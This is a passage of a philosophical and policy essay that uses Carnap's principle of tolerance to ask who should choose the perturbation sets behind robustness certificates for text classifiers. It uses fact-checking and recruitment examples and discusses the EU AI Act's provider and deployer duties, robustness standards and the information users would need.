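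*Was Carnap Entirely Wrong, After All?* (Stein 1992) presents this partly as a revision of Carnap. Stein thinks that a framework for physics has to include some of the theory's own principles, so a fundamental change of theory is also a change of framework. Scientists who make such a change learn something and make a practical decision at the same time. Stein accepts that this blurs a distinction dear to Carnap.

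Stein also recalls an occasion when Carnap treated a choice of this kind as open to reason. In 1951, Stein heard Quine present his criticisms at the University of Chicago. As Stein remembers it, Carnap said that he and Quine disagreed about whether science would gain more from formal languages or from a freer use of ordinary language, and not about any fact. Carnap thought that people should pursue both programmes. If he and Quine could live for two hundred years, he said, they might agree on which had been more successful. Quine accepted this description of their dispute. Stein published the story about forty years later and does not claim to quote Carnap word for word, but it fits what Carnap wrote about how theoretical knowledge influences the choice of a framework.

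Carus (2017), in *Carnapian rationality*, also argues that the principle of tolerance can be part of a coherent view of rationality. The encyclopedia credits him with developing Stein's idea in more detail. Damböck (2024), in *Carnap's Scientific Humanism*, describes a similarly ambitious Carnap, who thought science could make human decisions more rational with the help of nonpartisan values for good reasoning.

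This account describes the fact-checking case better than a strict division between goals and means does. Suppose a fact-checking organisation begins with the aim that no rewording should change a verdict, then learns that deceivers often leave the wording alone. It would be more sensible to change the aim than to look for a better way to achieve it. Under the new aim, a verdict has to depend on whether the evidence matches the claim's population and period. The organisation then has new facts to look for, such as which age groups a table covers. If published tables often omit this, it may have to limit its aim to claims for which the information exists.

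The account does not explain how people with different interests could reach agreement. A social media company may want verdicts that cause few complaints, while its readers want correct ones. Both groups can learn from experience and revise their aims for years without agreeing on a perturbation set. Both choices may be rational, but that does not give either group the right to choose for the other.

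### Choosing for other people

Carnap was mostly thinking of people who would use the language they chose. His physicists decide how to write physics and bear the inconvenience if they decide badly. Steinberger adds that people usually choose a framework together, because they need to state their rules exactly only when they deal with others. Even so, everyone in the group uses the result. Carnap's comparison with choosing a motor for a freight aeroplane is closer to certification, because the choice also affects people who don't make it, such as the crew and people under the flight path.

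Suppose a company sells a program that sorts job applications into "interview" and "reject", and certifies that certain rewordings do not change the label. The company is the certifier, an employer who buys the program is the user, and the applicants are affected third parties. Each may want a different perturbation set S. The company has a commercial reason to prefer a small one, because enlarging S can lower the certified accuracy of a given classifier but never raise it. The employer may want the label to stay the same when applicants add fashionable phrases. An applicant may want "led a team of six" to count the same as "was responsible for six people".

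These people also know different things. The company knows which sets its method can handle, and the employer knows what real applications look like. Applicants may know best how people in their trade, or people writing in a second language, describe the same experience. The company could learn much of this by asking, but it can complete a proof without knowing any of it.

### What European law requires

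The European Union's AI Act assigns legal duties to two of these three groups. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. In the example, the company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The strictest general duties apply to uses the Act classifies as high-risk, such as filtering job applications and sorting emergency calls. Kekatos and colleagues point out that the Act does not name fact-checking systems, and that the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, requires independent audits of very large platforms, not of fact-checkers.

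Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article mentions neither certificates nor perturbation sets, so the provider must work out which changes to an input matter, though the authorities may later disagree. For both of the uses mentioned above, the provider normally does the required conformity assessment itself.

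Article 13 concerns what the provider must tell the deployer. The instructions for use must state the level of robustness against which the provider has tested the system and which the deployer can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. The article does not mention perturbation sets either, but a provider who relies on a certificate probably could not comply without describing the set, since a certified accuracy means little without it.

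Under Article 26, deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a serious enough risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. An employer therefore has to watch for failures outside the certified set, but the article does not give it the power to choose the set. Deployers must also tell people, such as job applicants, when a listed high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Under Article 86, an applicant may also be entitled to an explanation of the system's part in a decision with serious effects. Neither article entitles the applicant to a list of the rewordings the provider tested.

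These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Technical standards may eventually settle some of what the articles leave open. ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. One property it covers is stability, which means that the output stays the same, or nearly the same, over a stated domain of inputs, such as a perturbation set. The method is general, so assessors still have to define the domain for their own system.

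In 2023, the European Commission also asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act's requirements, including robustness. Once the Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a system built to it meets the requirements it covers. A standard that named minimum perturbation sets for recruitment software would therefore shift part of the choice from providers to the committee that wrote the standard. Kekatos and colleagues suggest writing one of the audit duties in the Digital Services Act in a form that a computer can check. Whoever translated "robust" into that form would likewise have to decide which changes to include.

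### What a user would need to know

Cullen and colleagues ask what it would take for end users to deploy certificates. They find that research papers seldom give enough detail for a user to tell whether a method is suitable. Users may need to know how easy a method is to install, what resources it requires and how well it does on data like theirs. For example, a user can divide the many runs of randomized smoothing among several machines, whereas interval bound propagation takes so much memory that it limits model size. An international competition already compares the speed and success of methods that propagate bounds, but it does not include randomized smoothing.

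Users also need to be able to interpret the size of a certificate. Cullen and colleagues suggest instance space analysis, which maps where the examples in a collection lie and how much of the range of possible inputs they cover. A simpler option for text is available to an employer, who could take a hundred past applications, ask the provider for examples of texts just inside and just outside each perturbation set, and see whether the boundary makes sense. The employer could also measure certified accuracy on these applications, since the provider's test collection may be quite different.

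A newsroom would also need to know which part of the system the certificate covers. Even if the classifier gives the same label to every permitted rewording of a claim when the evidence stays the same, the program that searches for evidence may retrieve different documents for a reworded claim, and the label may change. Kekatos and colleagues found no method for combining guarantees about the separate parts into a guarantee about the published verdict.

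A certificate also depends on the scale of labels. Some fact-checking organisations use six ratings and others five, and there is no agreed way to convert one scale into another. If a reworded claim drops from the second-highest rating to the third, the certificate fails, but it might hold on a scale with only "true" and "false". The newsroom therefore can't compare two certificates by their perturbation sets alone.

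The code of the International Fact-Checking Network requires its signatories to describe their sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the check. A certifier could follow this example by publishing the word list or edit rule and enough of the method for someone else to repeat the proof. This would help specialists more than ordinary readers. Kekatos and colleagues write that a guarantee only experts can interpret has no democratic value, and they propose studies of how fact-checkers and readers understand certificates of different strength.

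### "The users must judge"

On the Carnapian reading, users have to judge whether a perturbation set suits their purpose, but this doesn't describe current practice well. In the earlier cases, researchers chose the sets, often to suit a method or to allow comparison with earlier results. Under the AI Act, providers will make most of these choices for high-risk systems, unless a standard already specifies the set. An employer can decline to buy the program, but that decision is about the whole product, and the perturbation set may have little effect on it.

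As a norm, the statement is more plausible, because users usually know better than certifiers what they want a certificate for. But it is fair to expect users to judge the set only if they can understand it, test it on their own texts, and reject or change it. A large newspaper might manage this, but a small employer that buys a finished program probably could not. Telling that employer to judge for itself would mainly give the provider someone to blame when the program fails.

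Cullen and colleagues say that a small organisation may be able to satisfy its auditors just by recording certificates. If so, the provider, the employer and the auditor could each assume that one of the others had checked whether the set was relevant.

The AI Act limits how far a provider can shift responsibility to the deployer. The provider's duty to make the system robust under Article 15 is separate from its duty to inform the deployer under Article 13, so it cannot meet the first by accurately describing a weak guarantee. The employer's duty to monitor the system does not cancel the provider's duties either.

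Even a well-informed user is not a substitute for the people affected. An employer can judge whether a certificate serves the employer's purpose, and if few second-language speakers apply, it may reasonably accept a set that ignores how they write. A second-language applicant has a different purpose and no say in the decision. The company could ask such applicants to write the alternative phrasings from which it builds the set, and ask other readers whether the results deserve the same label, but Articles 13, 15 and 26 do not require it to do either.
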